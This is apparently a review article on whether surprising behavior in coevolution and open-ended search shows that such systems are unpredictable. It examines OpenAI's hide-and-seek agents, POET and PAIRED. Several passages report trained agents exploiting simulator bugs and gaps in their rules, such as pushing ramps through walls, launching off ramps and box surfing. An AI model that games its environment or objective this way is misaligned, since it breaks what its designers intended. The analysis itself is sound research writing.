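# What Surprising Behavior in Coevolution and Open-Ended Search Shows About Predictability

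## Open-ended search, coevolution and what it means to predict a system

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods meant to keep producing new and different behaviors, designs or tasks, with no single goal at which to stop. Much of it works through coevolution, in which two or more parties, such as rival agents or agents and their environments, adapt to each other. The methods developed in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software, and machine-learning researchers have since adopted them. People in both fields have many stories of programs that did something nobody had planned. Some take these stories as a warning that more capable systems of this kind will be unpredictable, while others think they show much less. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "predict" can mean several different things.

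### How the programs work

An evolutionary algorithm imitates natural selection with data. It starts from a population of candidates, each with a digital genome, such as a list of numbers or a piece of code. The program copies genomes, changes parts of the copies at random, tests the new candidates and keeps those with higher scores, called fitness, as parents for the next round. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from more than 50 researchers, gives the example of a legged robot. The score might be the distance the robot travels before it falls, and the algorithm breeds from the controllers that got farthest. The score doesn't specify how the robot should move, so a controller can score well even if the movement doesn't look like walking.

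Reinforcement learning usually trains a single agent rather than breeding a population. The agent acts and receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts its internal settings to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) class genetic evolution as a slow process of adaptation and reinforcement learning as a much faster one, but say that many of the same principles apply to both. The most important similarity for prediction is that a person chooses the score and the search finds the behavior.

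In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did before it beat the best human Go players. Leibo and colleagues explain that this keeps the opponent at about the right strength. But an agent that forgets how to beat its earlier versions can cycle through the same few strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured this cycling in Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors try to crash one another inside a shared memory. A language model rewrote the warriors, and in each round a new one had to defeat earlier champions. Increasing the number of past opponents from one to ten reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

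Coevolution does not need a human-written score. In Tierra, a system that Thomas Ray described in 1991, self-copying programs share one memory and persist if they copy themselves. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, recount that evolution in Tierra started from one hand-designed program and produced parasites, then hyperparasites that lived off the parasites.

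Leibo and colleagues coined the word autocurriculum for the sequence of new challenges that competing learners create for each other. In their example, one person places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best answer is to line the edge, and after that there is nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the exercise becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports an autocurriculum in simulated hide-and-seek. Hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and seekers then learned to get in with ramps, and later by riding on top of a box.

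Challenges can also come from the surroundings. In procedural generation, an algorithm builds worlds with random variation, so agents rarely meet the same one twice. DeepMind's 3D training environment XLand2 has 25 billion possible task variants.

Ecoffet and colleagues contrast open-ended search with what they call directed search, in which the designer expresses the desired outcome as a score and optimizes it. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions that might produce something interesting and sees what emerges. For example, a researcher might hope to evolve intelligence by rewarding survival and reproduction, as natural evolution did. The program would not reward intelligence directly, and the researcher would be guessing that rewarding survival and reproduction might lead to it.

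### Surprise takes an observer

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those came from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. They treat it as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. Surprise therefore depends on both the program and the observer. The same robot gait can surprise a newcomer but not someone who saw a similar one last year, even if the program hasn't changed.

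Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended for a given observer if that observer finds its products both new and learnable. Their example is a machine that keeps designing aircraft. The designs are new to a mouse but mean nothing to it. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands them all and may find nothing new. An aerospace engineering student finds them new and can learn from them, so the machine is open-ended for the student.

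A report of surprise is harder to use as evidence than it looks, because a laboratory that reports ten surprises may have a strange system or may have had poor expectations. Readers make the opposite mistake when they overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. Lehman and colleagues warn of this hindsight bias and ask readers to allow for it before deciding that an experimenter should have known. Writing down a forecast before the run guards against both errors, because it records what the observer expected.

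### Predicting the result, the kind or the method

Expectations also differ in what they are about. Suppose a chess grandmaster sits down against a beginner. Anyone can predict the result. Chess even has numbers for it: the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, include a table that converts the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* works through a grandmaster rated 2650 against an opponent rated 1900. The gap of 750 points gives an expected score of 100%. A win therefore earns the grandmaster nothing, while a draw costs 5 rating points and a loss costs 10. And 1900 is a good club player; a true beginner would stand far lower. (The 100% is a table entry, not a guarantee. Grandmasters do sometimes lose to club players.)

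A chess coach could go further and predict the kind of game. The beginner will leave a piece undefended, and the grandmaster will take it and then trade pieces until the advantage is overwhelming.

In chess, the method is the exact sequence of moves, which nearly everyone fails to predict. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he doesn't know what moves Garry Kasparov would make, and that believing Kasparov is a highly intelligent player is a belief about who will win. A prediction of the method can also be partly right. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, a model that is given a position from a real online game and the players' ratings, and has to predict the move the person actually played. Its accuracy is measured as the share of positions in which it predicts the right move. Such a model can predict single moves well and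 still almost never predict a whole game. If it were right six times in ten, and each guess were independent of the others, its chance of predicting 30 moves in a row would be about one in 4.5 million.

Predictions at the middle level are hard to judge because a forecaster can describe a "kind" of behavior as broadly as they like. "The grandmaster will play well" is a safe prediction but contains almost no information, while "the grandmaster will win a knight before move 20" is much more informative and may be wrong. Anyone who claims to have predicted the kind of behavior a program showed needs to say how narrowly they had described it beforehand.

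For many uses, people care about the result and would be disappointed if they could foresee the method. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company wants the wording to be original, even surprising, but it needs to know in advance whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and sell the product. The paper also shows that a forecast of results can be too coarse. It describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an expected performance of 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a passenger can tell which trips to avoid. Another's may follow no pattern at all, and then the average is of little help to somebody about to set off.

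Chess is easier to forecast than open-ended search in one respect, because its rules define winning and no move can change them. An open-ended search may have no single score, so a forecaster must first specify which outcome to predict, such as whether new designs will keep appearing or whether any of them will be dangerous.

A search's results can be more predictable at one level than at another. Kumar and colleagues ran their search from 96 different starting warriors. Over the rounds, warriors from separate runs grew more alike in how they fared against 317 human-written opponents, while their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and showed only when the researchers pooled many runs. Wins and losses are also a rough measure of behavior, because two warriors can lose to the same opponent for different reasons. Still, someone who had seen a few runs would have had a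 better chance of predicting how the next champion performed than what its code looked like.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Sometimes "unpredictable" means only that the outcome was unforeseen because nobody predicted it. This is a historical claim, and we can check it by finding out what people expected. A more careful person might still have been able to predict the outcome.

A stronger claim is that the outcome was unforeseeable at the time, meaning that nobody could have predicted it with the knowledge then available. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* applies a similar standard to legal liability, under which the question is whether any available and conceivable diligent method would have predicted the harm, not whether the designers did. Evolutionary biologists have put figures on the difference that knowledge makes. In *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution*,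 Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues (2020) separate "data limits", where forecasters know too little, from "random limits", where chance limits the forecast. They compare two wild populations by r², the share of variation that a forecast from past data accounts for. For the beaks of one species of Darwin's finch, r² is about 0.14. Biologists know that drought changes which seeds are available, and therefore which beaks are favored, but they cannot forecast the droughts. For the balance of striped and unstriped stick insects, r² is about 0.90, apparently because predators concentrate on whichever form is common, which lets the rarer one recover. Better climate models might raise the figure for the finches even if the finches themselves stayed the same.

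Chance works differently in a computer because a seed, or starting number, determines all of a program's random choices. A researcher can usually repeat a run exactly by reusing its seed, but even someone who knows the seed may have to run the program to find out what it will produce.

In the strongest sense, a system is unpredictable if nobody can work out its outcome, even in principle, without running it. *Weak Emergence* (1997), by the philosopher Mark Bedau, makes this idea precise. It calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if the property can be derived from a system's rules and starting conditions, but "only by simulation". Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a living cell survives only with two or three living neighbors. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, throws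 off debris in all directions and settles down after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find that out is to run it. Bedau argues that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to simulate the system, though it would do so faster than we can.

Lehman and colleagues use a related theorem to explain why programs can surprise the people who wrote them. For many programs, nobody can work out the outcome without running them. That is true, but it does not show that any particular surprise came from such a program. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but many individual programs are easy to predict. So are many patterns in the Game of Life, some of which never change. *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit* proves a similar limit for biological evolution, but it does not rule out a predictive theory.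 Such a theory could map out the course that evolution takes, though it could not always be used to determine where evolution will never go.

A system with no shortcut for predicting its details may still have one at a coarser level. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld took the 256 simplest cellular automata, which are rows of on-off cells that update according to their neighbors, and looked for a simpler rule that would correctly track blocks of cells. They succeeded with 240. One of these, rule 110, can carry out any computation and so has no general shortcut, but it still had a predictable coarse description. They acknowledge that this description is trivial, since it amounts to the fact that a certain five-cell pattern can be present at the start but never appears afterward. So a system may be predictable at a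 coarser level only in ways that don't answer the questions people have about it.

Kumar and colleagues had more success predicting something that matters in Core War: the share of human-written opponents a warrior would defeat or tie. They trained a simple statistical model to estimate this share from the warrior's source code alone. The estimates accounted for about 46% of the variation among warriors outside the training data. Finding a warrior's true share takes 317 simulated battles of 80,000 steps each. The model was only a partial substitute for those simulations, and training it required a great many battles.

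### The question and the three main views

Three views differ on whether surprises in coevolution and open-ended search show that more capable systems of this kind are unpredictable, and if so, at what level and in what sense. The first is that they do. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) calls open-ended AI "intrinsically unpredictable", because a system that exists to produce novelty must keep departing from what its observers have seen. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) gives a mathematical version. In its formal model, a strong form of open-ended evolution is possible only where some questions about the system cannot be answered by any general method. The second view attributes the surprises to more ordinary causes, such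 as a bug in the simulator, a score that asked for the wrong thing, or people repeating only the best stories. The third view is that methods are often unpredictable but results are not, just as an observer can expect Kasparov to win a chess game without foreseeing his moves. If novelty itself causes the surprises, they should continue after engineers repair the simulator and the score. If faults cause them, they should become rare. If results are predictable, separate runs should end up in much the same place, even if they get there differently.

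## The hide-and-seek experiment and what its makers expected

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek against each other, and the agents developed strategies the team hadn't foreseen. The experiment is a useful first case because the researchers reported what they had expected as well as what happened. They also varied the setup enough to give some idea of when these strategies appear.

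### The game

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes a simulated 3D world with one to three hiders and one to three seekers. Each game has three to nine boxes and two ramps scattered around a square play area, which an algorithm divides with random walls and rooms. The agents are spheres that can move in any horizontal direction, turn, grab the closest object so that it moves with them, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees anything in a 135-degree cone in front of it that isn't blocked from view, and 30 range sensors around its body measure the distance to obstacles.

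A game lasts 240 time steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, in which the seekers can't move and nobody scores. After that, the hiders receive +1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-meter square gets −10. Agents get no points for using boxes or ramps, so they have a reason to touch them only if that helps them hide or seek.

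The agents learn by self-play. They all run the same neural network, which starts from random settings and plays both roles. When the team gave each agent its own network instead, the same six strategies appeared, but only after more games.

### Six stages

The strategies emerged in a fixed order, each countering the one before. The paper gives the number of games for the first five stages, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* adds the sixth.

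| Stage | What changed | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | From early on |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them as a shelter | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defense | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million |
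| 5. Box surfing | Seekers ride on top of a box to the shelter and jump in | About 380 million |
| 6. Surf defense | Hiders lock the boxes before building | 458 million |

These counts are approximate. Quanta Magazine puts box surfing at almost 390 million games, and another passage in the paper gives 132.3 million for reaching ramp defense.

The stages were very unevenly spaced. Hiders needed only 10 million games to learn to counter ramps, but seekers then needed 270 million to get around that defense, more than twice as many as had been played up to then. A lab that had stopped at 300 million games would have reported four stages and had no reason to suspect a fifth.

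The last defense, locking every box, was also incomplete because it takes time, and a team of one or two hiders often ran out of time before the seekers could move. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned this defense against box surfing, probably because the smaller teams could not carry it out.

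### How a seeker surfs on a box

By stage 4 the hiders have locked both ramps at the edge of the area, but seekers can still climb them. A seeker drags an unlocked box up to a ramp, climbs the ramp and steps across onto the box, which is too high to climb from the ground. It grabs the box and pushes itself forward, so the box slides across the floor with the seeker on top. The seeker jumps into the shelter when it gets there.

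This wouldn't work in the real world. A person walks by pushing backward against the ground. Someone who stands on a crate and holds on to it can push only against the crate, and the forward push on the person cancels the backward push on the crate. In the simulation, the "move" action applies a force directly to an agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. When a seeker grabs the box it is standing on, the two are tied together, so the force moves both.

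Surfing depends on several rules together. Seekers could not surf if they were unable to climb locked ramps, or if the force worked only on the ground. Each rule is a sensible simplification, and a designer who checked them one at a time would probably have approved them all.

### What the team expected

The researchers "originally believed" that ramp defense would be the last stage, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted that agents would chase, hide and build forts, was not surprised by ramp use or ramp defense, and then suspected that the program had run its course. The agents then began box surfing. The lead researcher, Bowen Baker, told Thor Benson of the news site Inverse that the team was "probably the most surprised" by it.

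These accounts are compatible, but some describe stronger expectations than others. Predicting forts means committing to an outcome beforehand, while finding ramp use unsurprising requires only that it look natural afterward. The designers had put two ramps in every game, so they had presumably thought about agents climbing them. None of the accounts quotes a forecast written before training, so all are open to the hindsight bias that Lehman and colleagues warn about. The most useful is the admission that ramp defense was expected to be the final strategy, because that expectation was specific and turned out to be wrong.

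OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the agents had found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported". By this account, the team had written the environment's rules without working out everything they allowed, so its gap in knowledge was at least as much about the environment as about the learning algorithm.

Outside the team, Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI firm Nnaisense, asked in Quanta Magazine whether the results should surprise anyone, since self-play had already produced new strategies in the video games Dota and StarCraft. He had a point, but his forecast was much less specific than the team's. Someone could confidently expect self-play to produce clever strategies without foreseeing that agents would ride on boxes.

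The paper's appendix describes a second, less discussed surprise. In a variant called the food protection game, the world contained 50 pellets of food, two seekers who scored by collecting them, and three hiders who lost whatever the seekers gained. The team hoped the hiders would build one large fort over as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and fence them in with boxes, which the researchers call "completely surprising". While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance and fetched a box once they had finished.

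The behavior was also repeatable. The game penalized hiders for standing too close to the outer wall, and the team tried several versions of this penalty. The hiders trapped the seekers in every version. This took half as much training without any penalty, and twice as much with a penalty that lasted the whole game. A researcher who had seen the first run could have predicted the others quite well.

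### Errors in the code and consequences of the rules

Agents found other ways to exploit their environment. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduces a list of these from OpenAI's announcement. The cases differ in how much they depended on flaws in the software.

An early setup had no penalty for leaving the play area. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, using it as a shield. This followed from the rules, which rewarded hiders for being out of sight wherever they were. The −10 penalty is meant to keep agents inside.

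Hiders also learned to get rid of the ramps altogether. Benson writes that they pushed the ramps through the outside walls at certain angles. The designers obviously meant the walls to be solid, so this is a simulator bug, an error in a simulated world's code or numerical physics that allows something the intended world would not.

Seekers found that they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI listed this with the exploits, and the most likely cause is an error in how the simulator handles collisions. But a real ball that hits a ramp fast enough will also leave the ground, so some of the effect may be legitimate, and the published description doesn't give enough detail to tell.

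Box surfing is mostly not a bug, though it breaks real physics and the paper lists it among agents' exploits of "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". The program pushed agents along wherever they stood, as its designers had told it to. Calling this a bug assumes that the designers intended agents to need a foothold, which they had never specified. Trapping the seekers in the food game involves no error at all. The rule kept seekers from moving themselves during the preparation phase, but it didn't stop others from moving them.

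Only one of these five cases is clearly a code error, and a second probably is. A perfect physics engine would have kept the ramps inside the walls but not prevented the endless running or the trap. It would have stopped box surfing only if the team had also rewritten the movement rule.

### How repeatable the progression was

Several findings suggest that the experiment was more orderly than the word "surprise" implies. The team trained the agents three times with different seeds, and the paper marks one sequence of stages for all three runs. But three runs is a small sample, and the paper gives only one set of game counts, so it is hard to tell how much the runs differed in when they reached each stage.

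The progression also depended on batch size, the amount of experience the training procedure uses for each adjustment of the network. With the standard batch of 64,000 short chunks of play, agents reached ramp defense in 34 hours. With half that batch size, they took longer but needed only slightly more games. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, they did not reach it within the number of games the team allowed. A group with less computing power could have run the same code and concluded that hide-and-seek produces nothing very interesting.

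Another condition was variety. Normally the number of agents, the number and shape of the boxes, all starting positions and the walls changed from game to game. The team removed this randomness step by step:

- With one hider against one seeker, and even with exactly seven boxes of fixed shape, all six stages still appeared.
- With no interior walls, teams of varying size got through four stages.
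- With no walls and one agent on each side, there were only two stages, and hiders ran around carrying boxes as shields instead of building forts.
- With the starting positions fixed as well, there were again two stages.

More randomness in the worlds therefore made the overall course of training more dependable. The authors call the progression "fairly robust" as long as the worlds vary. Someone who knew these results could predict fairly well how far a given setup would get, but the team had to run the experiments to learn them. Even then, no one could have learned from the list that stage 5 involved surfing.

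During training, a second network estimated how well each agent was likely to do. The team let this network see the whole world, including things hidden from the agents. When it saw only what the agents saw, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps with the same amount of computation.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" also says that the space of strategies in this world is "inherently bounded" and will probably not go beyond the six. This supports the idea that such a system can be predicted, at least in outline. There is a good argument for the limit, since a seeker has nothing left to move once every ramp and box is locked. But the same team had earlier expected only four stages, for much the same reason. The evidence from further training is also thin. Benson gives the total as nearly 500 million games, so the run continued for only about 40 million after surf defense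 appeared, while the gap before box surfing was more than six times as long. Hiders in small teams were also leaving some boxes unlocked, which the seekers could still move.

### Five tests of general ability

If the agents had really learned to use tools, the skill should help them in other tasks. The team built five tests from the same kinds of objects and compared three starting points for training: the hide-and-seek network, a network with random settings, and a network trained by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in.

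| Test | Task | Hide-and-seek network |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both others |
| Construction From Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
| Object Counting | Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
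| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as random settings, but learned slightly more slowly |

The hide-and-seek agents had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games, but this did not help them learn to build one around a cylinder. The researchers think the network had stored its skills in a tangled form that further training could not easily separate. The team also reset the network's final layer before each test, so every agent had to relearn part of how to act. On tests that involved moving objects into place, a network taken from stage 1, before any tool use, did about as well as one from the later stages. Memory and navigation did improve, and on Lock and Return the stage 6 network scored 20% higher than the stage 1 network.

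The agents coped well with small changes to the game. When the team tested them with up to six hiders or four ramps, more than they had met in training, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. The tests suggest that the agents were good at this game and had a modest head start on some related tasks. The shelter test gives little support for reading box surfing as a sign of versatile problem solving. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the behavior seemed humanlike but that it wasn't clear the agents organized their knowledge as people do.

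### Later versions

Other groups have since returned to hide-and-seek, usually with a changed or simplified game. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, used a small version with a single fixed room, two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Yi Wu worked on both this study and the original. Their agents learned running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defense, in that order. The method restarts games from situations in which the agents are learning fastest, and it needed half as much experience as ordinary self-play. They describe the game as having a known equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own alone, so researchers could say in advance where training on this small version should end up.

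Box surfing is not among their four stages, probably because the hiders use the only box to block the doorway and can lock it there, which leaves the seeker nothing to ride. The original team's one-room version, with two boxes and a ramp, also stopped at ramp defense. Because agents could not lock the ramp in that version, the hiders used a different method from the one in the larger world and pulled the ramp into the room with them before they closed the doors.

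Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) report a much looser replication in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. Because their agents could fly, the researchers left out the ramps and had hiders block windows and doors. Running, chasing and fort building all appeared, but hiders received a reward for each opening they closed and practiced on four levels of increasing difficulty. Without those levels, hiders only ran away. This is weak evidence that forts emerge by themselves, since the rewards and training levels largely steered hiders toward building them. The researchers also count flying up through a window as "ramp use", which shows how easily a stage can reappear if it is described broadly enough.

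In the most recent version, *AgentGarten* (2026), a pretrained AI model controls one hider and one seeker. It sees the world through first-person images and acts by writing short Python programs. The agents play rounds of five games and write down lessons after each round for the next. Hiders were building shelters with panels by round 4, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10, after no more than 50 games. *AgentGarten* warns against comparing this directly with the 100 million games of 2019, because the new agents already knew about objects and tools. Their training data may also have included accounts of the original experiment. *AgentGarten* does not mention box surfing.

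A small group could now rerun the full experiment. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the environment to run on a single graphics card and estimated from the simulator's speed that the whole progression would take about a day and a half. We can't tell from this estimate whether the same stages would reappear.

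The early stages have therefore held up better than the late ones. Forts and ramp use appeared again under quite different training methods, so they look like natural consequences of giving hiders and seekers these objects. The evidence for box surfing still comes only from the original lab's runs. The later versions don't count against it, because they used smaller worlds, different ways of moving or far fewer games.

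### What the forecast missed

The team expected new strategies to stop appearing after four stages, but there were six. The hiders' reward was not easy to predict either. Someone who had heard that the hiders had learned to stop box surfing would naturally have expected their reward to recover, but it kept falling.

Whether the forecast got the kind of behavior right depends on how narrowly one reads it. A forecast that each side would use the objects to undo the other side's last move would have covered every stage after the first, including box surfing, but a narrower forecast that seekers would get in by bringing a ramp to the shelter would have failed at stage 5. In the food game, the team correctly expected the hiders to build a barrier but was wrong about what they would put inside it.

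The team did not foresee the method of box surfing, but it may have been predictable. The researchers had written the movement rule themselves, and they knew that agents could climb a locked ramp and that the hiders were leaving boxes unlocked. A tester who spent an afternoon working out what a seeker could still do with a locked ramp might have found the trick. But that is easy to say after watching the videos, and seven researchers who knew the rules did not think of it.

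## Environments that evolve with their agents, and generated worlds

The hide-and-seek agents kept changing their tactics for hundreds of millions of games, but the rules of their world and its stock of boxes and ramps stayed the same. Other systems change the environment as well. Some evolve obstacle courses alongside the robots that walk them, some train a program to design levels, and some draw on billions of generated tasks. Researchers often call the resulting behavior "emergent", which can mean either that nobody specified it, as is normal for anything that learns, or that it contradicted the researchers' stated expectations, as box surfing did. Most of the behaviors reported from the systems below were unspecified, and very few contradicted a stated expectation.

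### How POET works

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolved obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them. Each agent is a simulated two-dimensional walker with two legs and motors in its hips and knees. Its score rises with the distance it covers, drops slightly when it tilts or uses a lot of motor force, and drops by 100 if it falls over. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

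A run starts with one flat course and one untrained walker. POET then repeats three steps:

1. **Mutation.** POET copies courses on which the walker already scores at least 200 and randomly changes such things as the width of the gaps, the height of the stumps or the roughness of the ground. It throws out a new course if the walker that would start there scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and it gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.
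2. **Training.** Each walker practices on its own course. The training method, called evolution strategies, tries 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's neural network and shifts the network toward the copies that scored better.
3. **Transfer.** At intervals, POET tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

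The experiments kept up to 20 courses active at a time, and the oldest dropped out to make room for new ones.

Someone who knew only these rules could predict that the courses would get harder about as fast as the walkers improved, but not which courses would appear, because the mutations are random. A course can also pass the filter without being solvable, since a walker can score 50 by getting only part of the way.

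### Direct training, hand-made curricula and a detour

Wang and colleagues tested whether walkers could learn the hard courses without POET. They took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers from scratch on each with the same training method, five times per course. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on a steep staircase and 19.2 on a mixture of gaps and stumps, all far below 230. The walkers tended to stop in front of the obstacles, because falling lost them 100 points and standing still lost them almost none. One put a foot down to the bottom of the first gap and balanced there until time ran out.

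A stronger comparison used a curriculum, a series of courses that began with flat ground and increased the obstacles in small steps toward the target. The walker moved to the next course whenever it did well enough. The team grouped the targets by how many of three thresholds they passed, for stump height, gap width and roughness. The curriculum could often solve targets that passed one threshold, but it fell well short on those that passed two or three. POET took an average of 638 rounds to solve a course in the easiest group and 2,178 in the hardest.

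These comparisons favor POET in two ways. The team chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved, so POET could not fail. And each curriculum run received only as much training as POET had used on the target's own line of ancestor courses, which is much less than a whole POET run uses. The results show that POET found solutions the simpler methods missed, but not that it would solve a hard course chosen in advance, which the paper says POET cannot guarantee.

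The paper also describes a walker that improved on a flat course after training on a harder one. On the flat course, it had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. At round 400, POET copied the course and added small stumps, and the walker's copy kept tripping over them because it crouched. Over several hundred rounds, the copy learned to stand up and jump. At round 1,175, POET tried it on the original flat course, where it beat the crouching walker and took its place. It then developed a faster gait that used less energy. After the same amount of training, the crouching gait scored 309 and the upright one 349. The team also trained the crouching walker on the flat course alone for 3,000 rounds, and it never stood up.

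So a walker learned how to cross a course without obstacles by practicing on a course with them. Nobody had specified this, but it was consistent with what the researchers expected. They had built the transfer step because they thought skills from one course might help on another, and they wrote that nobody could predict where or when this would happen.

Transfer seems to have mattered a great deal. In three runs without it, POET solved no courses that passed all three thresholds. In runs with transfer, about half of the nearly 19,000 attempts per run ended with a transferred agent replacing the course's current agent, but the team later concluded that many of these were false positives, in which the new agent had scored well by chance. A stricter test cut the replacement rate to 22% and produced equally hard and varied courses with about 80% of the computation.

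### Measuring whether new courses keep coming

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) ran the stricter test in *Enhanced POET*, where they also addressed a limit they had pointed out a year earlier. The original courses contained only a few kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size, so the search would eventually run out of new ones. In the new version, a small neural network sets the height of the ground at each horizontal position. As mutations enlarge this network, it can produce landscapes of any complexity.

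POET still needed a way to recognize a new course, because comparing gap widths and stump heights no longer worked. The team ranked all past and present walkers by their scores on the course. If the ranking differs from those on earlier courses, the course probably requires something different. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised comes last on flat ground because it wastes energy, but it comes first on a course with many high stumps because it can step over them. The method needs no description of the terrain, so researchers could apply it to quite different environments. On the original kind of course, it required 82% more computation than the hand-made comparison to reach the same variety.

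The researchers measured continuing novelty with ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it was neither too hard nor too easy for the walkers produced so far in the run, and if POET eventually solves it. This excludes impossible courses and trivial variations on old ones.

The count leveled off after about 20,000 rounds in the original POET. In Enhanced POET it was still climbing when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to learn. They still expect the count to flatten eventually, because this walker can physically cross only a limited range of terrain.

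This is a fairly good example of a successful prediction about an open-ended system. In 2019 the team wrote that the original version could "max out" its difficulty, and in 2020 they measured the leveling off. Their forecast was about how long novelty would last and what would end it, and they could make it without knowing any particular course. However, the count only measures whether a course was new to the walkers, and a person might find later stretches of jagged ground much like earlier ones.

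The team repeated the comparison with simpler methods on 15 courses from the beginning, middle and end of five runs, this time adding PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. On their own, PPO and the original training method each solved some of the earlier courses but none of the late ones. Curricula that gradually changed flat ground into the target landscape also did much worse than POET on the middle and late courses.

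Most walkers could handle their own course but not those created much later, and they often failed on earlier ones too. A walker's success on a hard late course therefore didn't reliably predict how it would do on a simpler one.

Wang and colleagues describe some of the skills, such as bracing for a landing after a long fall, as "beyond what we might even expect possible". This is the closest they come to reporting a failed expectation, but they don't say what they had thought the limit was. They are more explicit about the search in general, writing that such algorithms "will not tell us our destinations ahead of time".

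### An adversary that designs levels

POET creates courses at random and then filters them. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, instead trained a neural network to design levels. If the designer is rewarded whenever the agent fails, the easiest way for it to succeed is to make the level impossible. In a grid world where the agent must reach a goal, for example, the designer walls off the goal. Placing the walls at random doesn't work well either, because random blocks rarely form anything like a maze.

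Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the antagonist plays the same levels on the designer's side. The designer's reward is an estimate of regret, the gap between what was achievable on a level and what the protagonist achieved:

regret = (antagonist's reward) − (protagonist's reward)

Suppose reaching the goal quickly is worth up to 1 point. If the goal is walled off, both agents and the designer get 0. If the level is empty, both agents get nearly 1 and the designer gets about 0. If the antagonist solves a simple maze for 0.8 and the protagonist fails, the designer gets 0.8. With a longer maze that the antagonist solves more slowly, for 0.6, the designer would get only 0.6. The designer therefore does best with the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. When the protagonist learns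 to solve that level, the designer has to find a harder one.

The levels should therefore be solvable and just beyond the protagonist's ability, and both can be predicted from the reward alone. Dennis and colleagues also proved a stronger result. If the rewards clearly separate success from failure, and some strategy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then a strategy that minimizes its worst-case regret will also succeed on all those levels. The theorem applies regardless of how the strategy is found. They also showed that the protagonist has such a strategy if the three networks reach an equilibrium, but note that networks trained against each other may not reach one.

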